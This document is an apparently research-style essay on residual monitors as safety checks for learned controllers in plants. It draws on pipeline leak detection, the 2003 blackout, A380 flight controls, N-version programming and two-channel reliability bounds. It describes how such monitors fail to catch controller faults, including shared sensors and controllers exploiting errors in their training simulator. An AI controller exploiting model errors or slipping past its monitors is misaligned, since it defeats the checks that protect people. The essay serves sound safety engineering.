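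Khorasgani and colleagues suggest filling gaps in the data with simulations, though they warn that field data are usually more reliable. A simulation of the tank would not fill this gap if its pump delivered exactly the commanded flow, but a short experiment would. Sheikhi and colleagues describe active diagnosis, in which engineers choose inputs that make faults easier to detect, and the same idea works for calibration. With the level at 2.5 metres and a draw of 0.20, an operator could command 0.5 for five minutes. The level would rise to about 3.3 metres, and the pump's shortfall would leave a total residual of −75 mm, ten times the noise. Testing the outflow meter at 0.5 would be harder, because the town would have to open its hydrants to draw that much.

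## How have residual monitors performed on real infrastructure?

Pipelines, power grids and aircraft have used residual monitors for decades. In the cases below, people or conventional control rules chose the commands, so the records show how the monitors behave in service and how people respond to them, but not whether they catch a failing learned controller. The pipeline records are the most detailed. They include a rupture in which the residual triggered an alarm within minutes, but control room staff explained it away for most of a day.

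### Leak detection on an oil pipeline

A pipeline leak detector applies the town tank's balance to a long pipe. Over any period, the oil entering minus the oil leaving should equal the change in the oil stored inside. The stored amount is harder to determine than a tank's level, because oil compresses and steel stretches under pressure. When the pumps start, more oil can enter than leave for a while without any leak. A real-time transient model accounts for this by simulating pressure and flow along the whole pipe as the pumps start, run and stop.

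Enbridge, a Canadian company, used such a model on Line 6B, a 30-inch crude oil pipeline that ran 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. After the line ruptured, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the system in its *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) Group Chairman Factual* (2012). The model contained the pipe's diameters, lengths and elevations, the pump stations, and the positions of valves and instruments. It took in live measurements, calculated the expected flows and pressures, and raised an alarm when too much oil was unaccounted for. The table converts its three thresholds into leak rates.

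| Period | Missing oil that raised an alarm | Equivalent steady leak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 50 cubic metres | 600 cubic metres an hour |
| 20 minutes | about 100 cubic metres | 300 cubic metres an hour |
| 2 hours | about 300 cubic metres | 150 cubic metres an hour |

As with the tank, a longer wait reveals a smaller leak, but waiting helps less and less because the threshold has to rise with time. Even the smallest leak in the table is large. On the morning after the rupture, an operator put the flow at about 1,500 cubic metres an hour, so a leak of a tenth of that could have gone unnoticed. The tank's leak of 0.01 cubic metres a second, or 36 cubic metres an hour, would never have raised an alarm on Line 6B.

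The model also assumed that the pipe was full of liquid. If the pressure falls below the oil's vapour pressure, some of the oil turns to vapour and forms a pocket in the pipe, which pipeline engineers call column separation. This usually happens near hills, after too much oil drains out during a shutdown, and operators pump until the pocket closes. While the pocket fills, less oil leaves the pipe than enters it, as in a leak. Enbridge therefore treated the model's alarms as invalid during column separation.

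### The rupture of Line 6B

Line 6B broke near Marshall, Michigan, at about 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, during a planned shutdown. Pressure readings at the Marshall pump station fell to zero, and the five-minute leak alarm sounded at 6:03. An analyst told the operator that column separation had caused the alarm. The operator agreed and said the separation would probably last until the restart at four the next morning. The alarm cleared by itself at 6:06, and neither of them investigated why the column had separated.

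No leak alarm sounded overnight while oil drained out of the broken pipe. A volume balance has nothing to measure when no oil passes the meters, a weakness that the industry's standard for leak detection software warns about.

The next shift started the pumps at about 4 a.m. The five-minute alarm sounded at 4:12, the twenty-minute alarm at 4:16, and the two-hour alarm by 4:57. Company rules required operators to shut the line down if they couldn't restore the column within ten minutes. The shift instead followed an unapproved draft, which let them first calculate how long the pocket would take to fill, and they pumped for almost an hour. The analyst advised calling these alarms false. After a discussion with a supervisor, who told them to "either consider it a leak, or try it again", they tried again from about 7:10 until 7:54 and received more alarms.

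The shift's own estimates suggested a leak. The shift estimated that about 630 cubic metres had drained out during the shutdown, so a similar amount should have refilled the pipe. They had pumped in about 1,600 and taken out about 270 near the far end. These rough figures leave some 700 cubic metres unexplained, more than twice the two-hour threshold. A vapour pocket can account for missing oil only up to the size of the pocket. One shift leader said they had either packed the oil into the line somewhere or put it on the ground, and the analyst thought it had gone into the line. An operator at the terminal thought it looked like a leak, but his colleagues dismissed the idea.

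Other evidence of the leak was available. In the previous year, Enbridge had attributed three leak alarms on the line to column separation, all well downstream of Marshall, where the ground is nearly flat. The pressures on both sides of the Marshall station had also dropped to zero at shutdown. The night shift missed this because it reviewed the records only as far back as its own restart. An operator on the third shift found the drop, and a shift leader raised it with a regional manager, who was not convinced because nobody had phoned about a smell. At 11:17 a.m. a gas utility employee called to report oil in a creek.

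The NTSB (2012) found that the control room missed the rupture for more than 17 hours. The two restarts accounted for 81 per cent of the 843,444 gallons (about 3,200 cubic metres) that escaped. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the cleanup had cost more than $767 million by the time of the report. The board blamed the rupture on corrosion and fatigue cracks, and the long release on failures throughout the organisation.

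The residual detected the leak, raising an alarm after five minutes and again whenever oil flowed. The problem was the rule for discarding alarms. A rupture lowers the pressure, low pressure produces vapour, and vapour invalidates the model. The analysts were probably right that the line contained vapour, but the leak had caused it. Any monitor that switches itself off outside its model's valid range has this weakness if the fault it should detect can push the plant out of that range.

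In 1991, another line run from the same control centre broke in Grand Rapids, Minnesota. Operators pumped into it for more than an hour because they suspected column separation and an instrument error, and about 40,500 barrels escaped. The company adopted its ten-minute rule after that accident, but the night shift at Line 6B worked around the rule 19 years later.

The operators responded to low pressure by trying to bring extra pumps into service. A learned controller tasked with holding the pressure might do the same. The residual would reveal the missing oil, as it did in 2010, but a person or an automatic rule would still have to act on it.

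### Who notices a leak first?

Line 6B was an extreme case, but control rooms were seldom the first to notice a leak. Shaw, Phillips and colleagues (2012), in *Leak Detection Study*, examined accident reports that operators had filed with the US pipeline regulator between January 2010 and July 2012. On hazardous-liquid lines, 197 releases occurred along the pipeline route, outside company sites. The control room identified about 17 per cent of these first, while members of the public found 45 and local company staff found 38. Leak detection software was working during 86 of the releases and identified 17 of those 86 (20 per cent).

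The American Petroleum Institute and the Association of Oil Pipe Lines criticized a draft of the study in *Comments on PHMSA's Draft Leak Detection Study* (2012). They objected that it contained no measurements of how detectors performed in the field, such as false alarm rates, and that it relied on interviews with nine of about 350 liquid pipeline operators. They also pointed out that, for small spills with no serious consequences, companies did not have to answer the questions about detection software, and that the study had treated these blanks as poor reporting.

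The last objection affects the 17 per cent figure, because the published counts include a first identifier for only 154 of the 197 releases. Control rooms were the first to identify 33 of those 154, or 21 per cent. The objection applies less to the figure for detection software, because that figure covers only cases in which the operator reported that the software was working.

Even so, the 20 per cent figure is weak evidence of how well the software catches leaks above its detection threshold. The average release from the pipe itself was 29,230 gallons, or about 111 cubic metres, and 104 of the 132 such releases were smaller. On Line 6B, a loss of 111 cubic metres over two hours would have raised no alarm, though a passer-by can notice a slick a thousandth of that size. Many of the missed leaks were probably below the software's threshold.

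Shaw and colleagues also found that in several of the larger releases, procedures may have allowed controllers to ignore alarms or restart pumps. The two trade associations took a similar view of the Marshall release, complaining that the study counted its costs as avoidable through better detection although investigators had largely blamed the control room's management.

### Alarms after the settlement

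Enbridge later agreed to a court-supervised settlement with the US government that changed both its detectors and its rules for responding to alarms. Enbridge (2021) reported the results to the Environmental Protection Agency. An operator, a leak detection analyst and a senior adviser now receive every alarm. If they can't rule out a leak within ten minutes, the operator must stop the line and close its valves without asking permission. Column separation is no longer enough to dismiss an alarm. On a running line, the team must find its cause and account for the missing oil. After a shutdown, they must calculate how long the pocket should take to fill and stop the line again if filling takes longer.

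The company also added a 24-hour balance, which raises an alarm if more than 3 per cent of the oil goes missing, with a lower threshold on some lines. On a line that carries 1,500 cubic metres an hour, 3 per cent is 45 cubic metres an hour, less than a third of the smallest leak that the old two-hour alarm could find. But in 2020 the flow on three lines fell below the levels at which engineers had set the thresholds, and the 24-hour alarms there could no longer detect leaks of the intended size with 95 per cent confidence. Faulty meters on other lines had also produced imbalances without a leak. Over six months, the company suspended part of its balance monitoring 67 times for meter failures, maintenance and the passage of inspection tools, although backup methods covered the gaps.

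For large breaks, Enbridge built a separate detector that does not use the flow balance. Enbridge's *Rupture Detection System Test Report* (2017) defines a rupture as a leak large enough to detect with at most one false alarm a year. A decision tree checks the pressures on both sides of each pump station and the status of the pumps for patterns such as a sudden fall in pressure, or two pressures that converge when the pump should keep them apart. An alarm automatically starts shutting down the line.

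Engineers replayed data from the 2010 rupture at Marshall through the detector. Within a minute, the pressure had fallen from about 480 pounds per square inch to 1 on one side of the station and from 200 to 3 on the other. The detector raised an alarm within 10 seconds. This is weak evidence that it would catch future ruptures, because the engineers had adjusted its thresholds until it caught the important historical ones quickly.

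The detector was also run on 48.5 line-years of normal records from 26 lines and raised three false alarms, about one per line every 16 years. That is well within a limit of one a year for each line, but it comes to about 1.6 a year across all 26 lines. Whether the detector met its target therefore depends on whether the limit applies to each line or to the whole control room.

The flow balance is much noisier. Enbridge (2023) listed every leak alarm on its US Lakehead system from 19 October to 2 December 2022. All 39 alarm events in those 45 days came from the flow balance over periods of up to two hours, and none came from the 24-hour balance or the rupture detector. The company confirmed no leak of a barrel or more on the main lines in that time. Line 4 produced 14 of the alarm events. The team cleared 33 of the 39 without a shutdown, usually within a few minutes, and recorded the other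 six as requiring one.

| Date | Line | Recorded cause | Time before restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October | 6A | Changing flow conditions | 3.8 hours |
| 3 November | 1 | Interrupted communication | 1.3 hours |
| 3 November | 4 | Maintenance in the field | Line already stopped |
| 15 November | 4 | Error in the leak detection system | Line already stopped |
| 16 November | 4 | Changing flow conditions | 3.6 hours |
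| 1 December | 14 | Column separation | 3.7 hours |

If this rate held all year, the control room would receive over 300 leak alarms, nearly all of them false. An experienced analyst who assumed that an alarm was not a leak would almost always be right. That makes it dangerous to leave the decision to judgement, which is why the ten-minute rule requires proof that the cause is harmless. On 1 December the cause was column separation, as the analysts had supposed in 2010. This time the operator began stopping the line nine minutes after the alarm and restarted it only after an investigation, losing less than four hours of pumping.

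### A power grid with the wrong map

Grid operators use residuals to check a whole network at one moment. They measure power flows and voltages at many points, and a program called a state estimator finds the voltages that best fit all the readings. It chooses the state x that minimises

J(x) = Σ ((z_i − h_i(x)) / σ_i)²

where z_i is a reading, h_i(x) is the value that the network equations give for it, and σ_i is the size of its usual error. The differences that remain after the best fit are the residuals. A large J means that some readings are wrong or that the equations describe the wrong network.

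The equations depend on which lines are in service. Suppose two identical lines connect the same two substations and each carries 100 megawatts. One disconnects, and the other then carries 200. If the program still treats both as connected, it must assign them equal flows, because identical lines share the power equally. The best fit is 100 each, so the residuals are −100 megawatts on the disconnected line and +100 on the other. The residuals vanish once somebody corrects the list of lines.

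The final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) describes how the state estimator at the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw the reliability of much of the Midwestern grid, stopped running automatically on 14 August 2003. Shortly after noon, the estimator returned a solution with a large mismatch. An analyst traced it to a line in Indiana that was out of service, but whose status did not reach the program automatically. He corrected the status and had a good solution by 1 p.m. To investigate, however, he had switched off the timer that ran the program every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before he went to lunch.

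Staff noticed at about 2:40 p.m. and restarted the timer, but the estimator failed again because another line had disconnected at 2:02. That line was in a neighbouring operator's area in southern Ohio, and its status did not reach MISO's model either. An engineer suspected it, but a MISO operator wrongly told him it was in service. They learned it was out at about 3:30, when they called the neighbouring operator. The estimator was back in full automatic operation by 4:04. The cascade that cut power to about 50 million people began two minutes later.

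The residual was right both times, since the network had changed and the model had not. But MISO needed a good solution from the estimator to calculate which further failures the grid could survive. While its staff looked for the error, they could not warn that losing another major line in northern Ohio would overload the rest. The task force put much of the blame elsewhere, including on overgrown trees and a failed alarm system at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy, so a working estimator might not have prevented the blackout.

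A forecast that checks a learned controller's commands would be just as unreliable until somebody corrected its model.

### Oscillating control surfaces on the A380

Airbus uses a residual for a much narrower task on its A380 airliner, detecting unwanted oscillation in control surfaces such as ailerons. An electronic fault in the loop that drives a surface can make it swing back and forth. The swings load the structure, so the aircraft must either detect small ones quickly or carry extra weight to withstand them. Philippe Goupil of Airbus described the monitor in *Oscillatory failure case detection in the A380 electrical flight control system by analytical redundancy* (2010).

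A model of the hydraulic actuator receives the same position command as the real actuator and predicts where the surface should be. The monitor confirms a failure once the residual has alternately crossed a positive and a negative threshold a set number of times.

False alarms matter because each one could take a healthy actuator out of use. The monitor has to avoid them through turbulence and hard manoeuvres over the whole life of a fleet, a far stricter requirement than the pipeline balance meets. A simple model only roughly reproduces how air loads slow a real actuator, but counting threshold crossings helps because these errors rarely push the residual past both thresholds in a regular rhythm. It also helps that engineers know the shape of the fault in advance, whereas a pipeline's flow balance has to respond to any missing oil.

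The command cancels out of the residual, so this design would not catch an oscillation that came from the flight control law, even though the swings could load the structure just as much.

### Plants that already run under learned controllers

A few companies have put learned controllers in charge of working plants. In early 2022 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa let one run a distillation column at a chemical plant in Japan for 35 days, and the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, later adopted it for regular use. The controller learned by trial and error on a simulator. Yokogawa reported that it checked the controller's behaviour against past operating data before connecting it to the existing control system, which kept its own safety functions.

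Google gave a learned system direct control of cooling in some of its data centres, with safeguards that Gamble and Gao described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Neural networks predict how possible actions will affect energy use, and the system discards actions it has little confidence in. It then checks the chosen action against limits the operators have set, and the local control system checks it again against its own limits. Operators can take over at any time, and the plant returns to conventional rules if the system fails.

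Neither account describes a physical model that runs beside the controller and compares its predictions with the plant's response. This is only weak evidence that the plants lack one, because companies do not publish every safeguard, and the existing control systems may well include such checks on individual pumps and sensors.

The published safeguards are mostly limits on commands and conditions. A level limit on the town tank would stop the slow overfilling that the residual misses, but not the overflow caused by a drifting gauge, because the controller keeps the gauge's reading at 3 metres.

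## How independent is the plant model from the controller it checks?

A monitor for a learned controller is useful only if it works when the controller fails. Two failures are independent if the chance of one is the same whether or not the other has happened. Suppose the tank's controller fails on one night in 1,000 and its monitor on one night in 100. If these failures are independent, both happen on one night in 100,000.

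The controller and the monitor may fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose a large fire breaks out on one night in 100. The controller fails in one fire out of ten, the monitor fails in every fire, and neither fails at any other time. Their separate failure rates are the same as before, but both now fail on one night in 1,000, and the monitor catches none of the controller's failures because it fails every time the controller does. How close a real controller and monitor come to this depends largely on what they share.

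### What a controller and its monitor can share

The plant model and the controller most obviously share a sensor. Suppose the tank's gauge has read 30 cm too low since installation, and the network fills the tank to a reading of 3.8 m when electricity is cheap. The water reaches the 4 m rim when the gauge reads 3.7 m. Until then the residual stays near zero, because the constant offset cancels, and a forecast of the level still shows 30 cm to spare. Software that cleans up a sensor's signal can cause the same problem. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) cites a 2008 accident in which an Airbus A330 used a poor algorithm to remove spikes from its angle-of-attack data, and warns that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in otherwise diverse designs.

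Calibration data can hide a fault that a model built from the drawings would reveal. Suppose the gauge registers only 95 cm for every metre of water. Engineers who estimate the tank's factor from a month of gauge readings get 0.57 instead of 0.6, and the residual then averages zero although the tank is full at a reading of 3.8 m. With the factor of 0.6 from the drawings, a net inflow of 0.1 cubic metres a second would shift the residual by −3 mm a minute, and the sum would pass 21.2 mm after about eight minutes of filling.

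Engineers' assumptions are harder to list, because nobody writes most of them down. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines on its way from Hong Kong to London in 2005. The aircraft had plenty of fuel, but the tanks feeding those engines were empty. Two computers managed the pumping between tanks, and the aircraft used whichever one was rated healthier. That computer had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the low fuel level, but the warning system used its measurements only if both computers had failed. The same mistaken criterion for a healthy computer therefore kept the faulty one in control of the pumps and prevented the warning.

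A monitor that shares a part with the system it checks does not always add risk. If the pump's valve sticks open, the tank overflows whether or not the monitor also relies on that valve. *Synergistic Simplex* makes a similar argument for cars. Its safety layer takes some information from the machine-learning side, such as the position of the lane, that must be correct for safe driving anyway. The safety proof holds only if the function that supplies this information is independent of the one the safety layer guards.

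### A controller trained in the monitor's model

Engineers often train a controller by trial and error in a simulator, because practice on a real plant is slow and risky. The simulator and the monitor both need a plant model, and the cheapest design uses one model for both. The harm from sharing a model depends on which check the monitor makes. The argument for the tank comes from its equations, not from an experiment.

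Suppose the simulated pump can deliver 0.5 cubic metres a second, but silt in the real intake limits it to 0.4. During a fire the town draws 0.5, the network commands 0.5 as it learned to do, and the water level falls by 60 mm a minute. The shared model predicts a steady level, so the residual is −60 mm every minute, which shows that the plant no longer behaves like the simulated one the controller trained on.

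A separate, more accurate model that included the limit of 0.4 would predict the fall correctly and leave the residual near zero, so the shared model is better for this check. The check also has the advantage of testing the model in exactly the states the controller takes the plant to. But it tests only whether the plant responds as the simulator did, so it would still miss a command of 0.3 in the same fire.

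A forecast of the command's effect, however, can miss a failure if it uses the same equation as the simulator that trained the controller. Suppose the simulated pump stops at once, while the real one takes a minute to stop. In the simulator, the network learned to fill the tank at 0.5 and stop at 3.95 m, which never caused an overflow. On the real tank, with a draw of 0.2, the pump adds another 18 cm after the stop command and the tank overflows. The forecast predicts a level of 3.83 m and raises no alarm, because it also assumes that the pump stops at once, the error that led the controller to learn to stop so late. A safety filter built on that equation would also allow the command.

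The residual from that equation would reveal the error the first time the pump stopped, since the level would be 30 cm higher than predicted. If the pump first stopped at 3 m, the operators would learn of the error before any water spilled.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), which trained walking controllers inside neural networks that had learned a robot's dynamics from 10,000 rows of recordings. The controllers fell in at most 0.2 per cent of 512 episodes simulated by the networks, but in all 80 episodes in a physics simulation. Even when given the true history leading up to these falls, the networks predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in only 0 to 12 per cent of cases.

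Sharing the model was only one cause, because the recordings contained no falls and a network fitted to them would probably have forecast another controller's falls badly too. A physical model doesn't need examples of an overflow to predict one. The study still shows how training can make a model's errors matter more, which researchers call model exploitation. The failed controllers had moved into simulated states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recordings as those of a controller that worked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that model exploitation is inevitable when the set of possible controllers is rich enough, but adds that small and rare errors are unlikely to matter much for safety in practice.

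A separately written model can catch errors that a controller learned from its simulator. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) checked two neural networks that drove flawlessly in their own simulators. It used a separate mathematical model of safe driving and a theorem prover, and found numerous situations in which the networks broke the safety conditions. It traced some of these to how the simulator modeled other drivers and chose starting positions. The paper also notes that when the simulator and the mathematical model disagree, the simulator is not always at fault. It relied on a specification document to decide which was right, and many projects lack one.

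The tank's engineers could therefore keep the training model for the residual and have a second team build a separate one for the forecast. But if that team also assumes that a pump stops on command, which is a natural simplification, the forecast will be no better.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers once hoped that programs written separately would rarely fail together. N-version programming depends on this, because several teams write programs from one specification and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs.

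*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, each working alone, wrote 27 programs to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

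Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 127 tests would have had failures in two or more programs. The statistic for the difference was 100.5, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

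The programmers had misunderstood the same things. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which fails in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused this.

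Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment covered only one problem and short programs, written mostly by people with less than a year of work experience, and that it doesn't show extra versions are useless. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

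The experiment concerns programs that do the same job, so it applies most directly to a second model of the same plant or a second copy of a controller. A residual check does a different job from the controller, which removes some shared mistakes, but not false beliefs that both designers hold about the pump or the gauge. Language models have made extra versions easier to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with them again. If one language model wrote both the simulator and the residuals, they would probably share some misconceptions.

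### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. Their example is the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could claim that it was free of faults. Its designers had only to show that it would fail on no more than one in 1,000 occasions when it had to act. The second channel is simple and hard-wired, so an engineer might plausibly claim that its design contains no faults.

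Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and let pB be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. The argument has three steps.

1. If B is perfect, the system never fails. It can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail together with A, so assume the worst, that it fails every time A does.
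3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. It gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the two probabilities multiply.

The result is

probability that both fail on a demand ≤ pA × pB.

With pA = 0.001 and pB = 0.01, the bound is 0.00001, or one demand in 100,000. Assuming independence gave the same figure for the tank, but here 0.01 is the chance that the monitor has any relevant flaw. The monitor in the fire example failed on one night in 100, so it certainly had a flaw, and its pB was 1.

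The bound does not cover causes of failure that both channels share, such as a faulty sensor or a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for these and suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value, which raises the total to about 0.00002. If engineers improved both channels until pA and pB were each 0.0001, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the shared-cause term would keep the total slightly above 0.00001.

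The same reasoning applies to a monitor that only raises an alarm, with the controller's failure rate per hour in place of pA. The added term then covers the failure mechanisms the controller and monitor share, such as reliance on a common gauge.

### Why a plain residual does not qualify

The tank's residual is one line of arithmetic, and engineers could prove that a program computes it correctly. That proof would not justify using a pB of 0.01 in the bound, because the monitor's job here is to respond whenever the controller is about to overflow or empty the tank. When the network commands 0.3 during the fire, a correct residual program returns a value near zero, so the monitor does not respond. The monitor is therefore certain to be imperfect at this job, so pB is 1 and the bound is 0.001 × 1, the controller's own failure probability.

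The residual does help with failures that come with a mismatch between plant and model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these make up 40 per cent of the controller's failures, and that a residual check with a pB of 0.01 covers them. The bound becomes

0.0006 + 0.0004 × 0.01 = 0.000604.

Nearly all the remainder is bad commands to a healthy plant. Cutting pB from 0.01 to 0.001 would lower the total by less than 1 per cent.

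Even the second term is too optimistic. If the outflow meter may be off by 2 per cent, the tank's balance is sure to detect a leak only if the leak exceeds 0.008 cubic metres a second, and some false gauge readings disturb the balance for only a minute. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish the program from the property it checks. The program may be perfect, but the property is an internal model of an outside event, and it matches that event better on some occasions than on others. They treat this match as a matter of reliability, so it can't be part of pB.

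Their example is American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in 1997. A monitor checked for failed data lines between the instruments by testing whether the data were physically plausible, and it rejected any roll rate above 40 degrees a second. The stalling aircraft was rolling faster than that. The monitor worked as designed and triggered a reset, and the pilots' displays went blank while they were trying to recover. As with the leak alarms on Line 6B, the check relied on an assumption about normal operation that an emergency made false.

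Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring the properties on which the safety of the whole system depends, rather than the requirements of single components. On the A340, they would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have raised an alarm much earlier than a low level in the engine tanks. For the town tank, the property is the water level. A float switch at 3.5 m that cuts power to the pump uses neither the gauge nor the plant model, and it trips whether a bad command or a worn part caused the high water. A pB of 0.01 is believable for something this simple, so the bound of 0.001 × 0.01 becomes a fair estimate for overflows, after adding the probabilities that the float sticks or the pump doesn't stop.

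The float gives less warning than a forecast would. A forecast also responds to bad commands, but it depends on the gauge, the outflow meter and the pump model, so a claim that it is perfect would be much harder to defend.

### What current guidance recommends

ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is a technical report that advises engineers on supervising AI in physical systems. It notes that mature safety standards do not yet cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. It sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety. If the town relied on the network to prevent overflows, the network would be part of a safety function, the most demanding category. If a separate float switch prevented them, the network would only influence how often the switch has to act, which is a lower category.

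ISO/IEC describe two main forms of supervision. In one, the system switches to a backup without AI, such as a simpler controller or a power shutdown, when a monitor detects a problem. In the other, a supervising function keeps the AI's output within safe limits. They list model residuals as a way to detect undesirable output, and analytical redundancy as one kind of redundancy. The monitor may itself use AI, but engineers then have to justify the design by considering how independent the monitor is from the system it checks.

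The report lists ways to make common faults less likely in redundant AI components, including different teams, training data and sensors. It is too optimistic in describing N-version programming with separately trained models as unlikely to produce errors on the same test cases, an assumption that did not hold for Knight and Leveson's programs. Elsewhere it gives safer advice, that engineers who rely on redundancy should demonstrate that common causes of failure are absent. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a more detailed specification on the same subject, is in preparation, and comments on a committee draft closed in April 2026.

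The second document is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance that the US cybersecurity agency published with eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The agencies advise operators to set thresholds at which a plant returns to control without AI, keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual control, and limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for such plants.

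Where AI is changing the control logic itself, CISA and its partners recommend safety thresholds, the output of alternative sensors, or changes of state that give a person the chance to intervene. A threshold of 3.5 m on the tank gauge that the controller already uses would satisfy this advice on its own, but it would never trip if the gauge's reading drifted downwards. An alternative sensor would remove this shared cause of failure.
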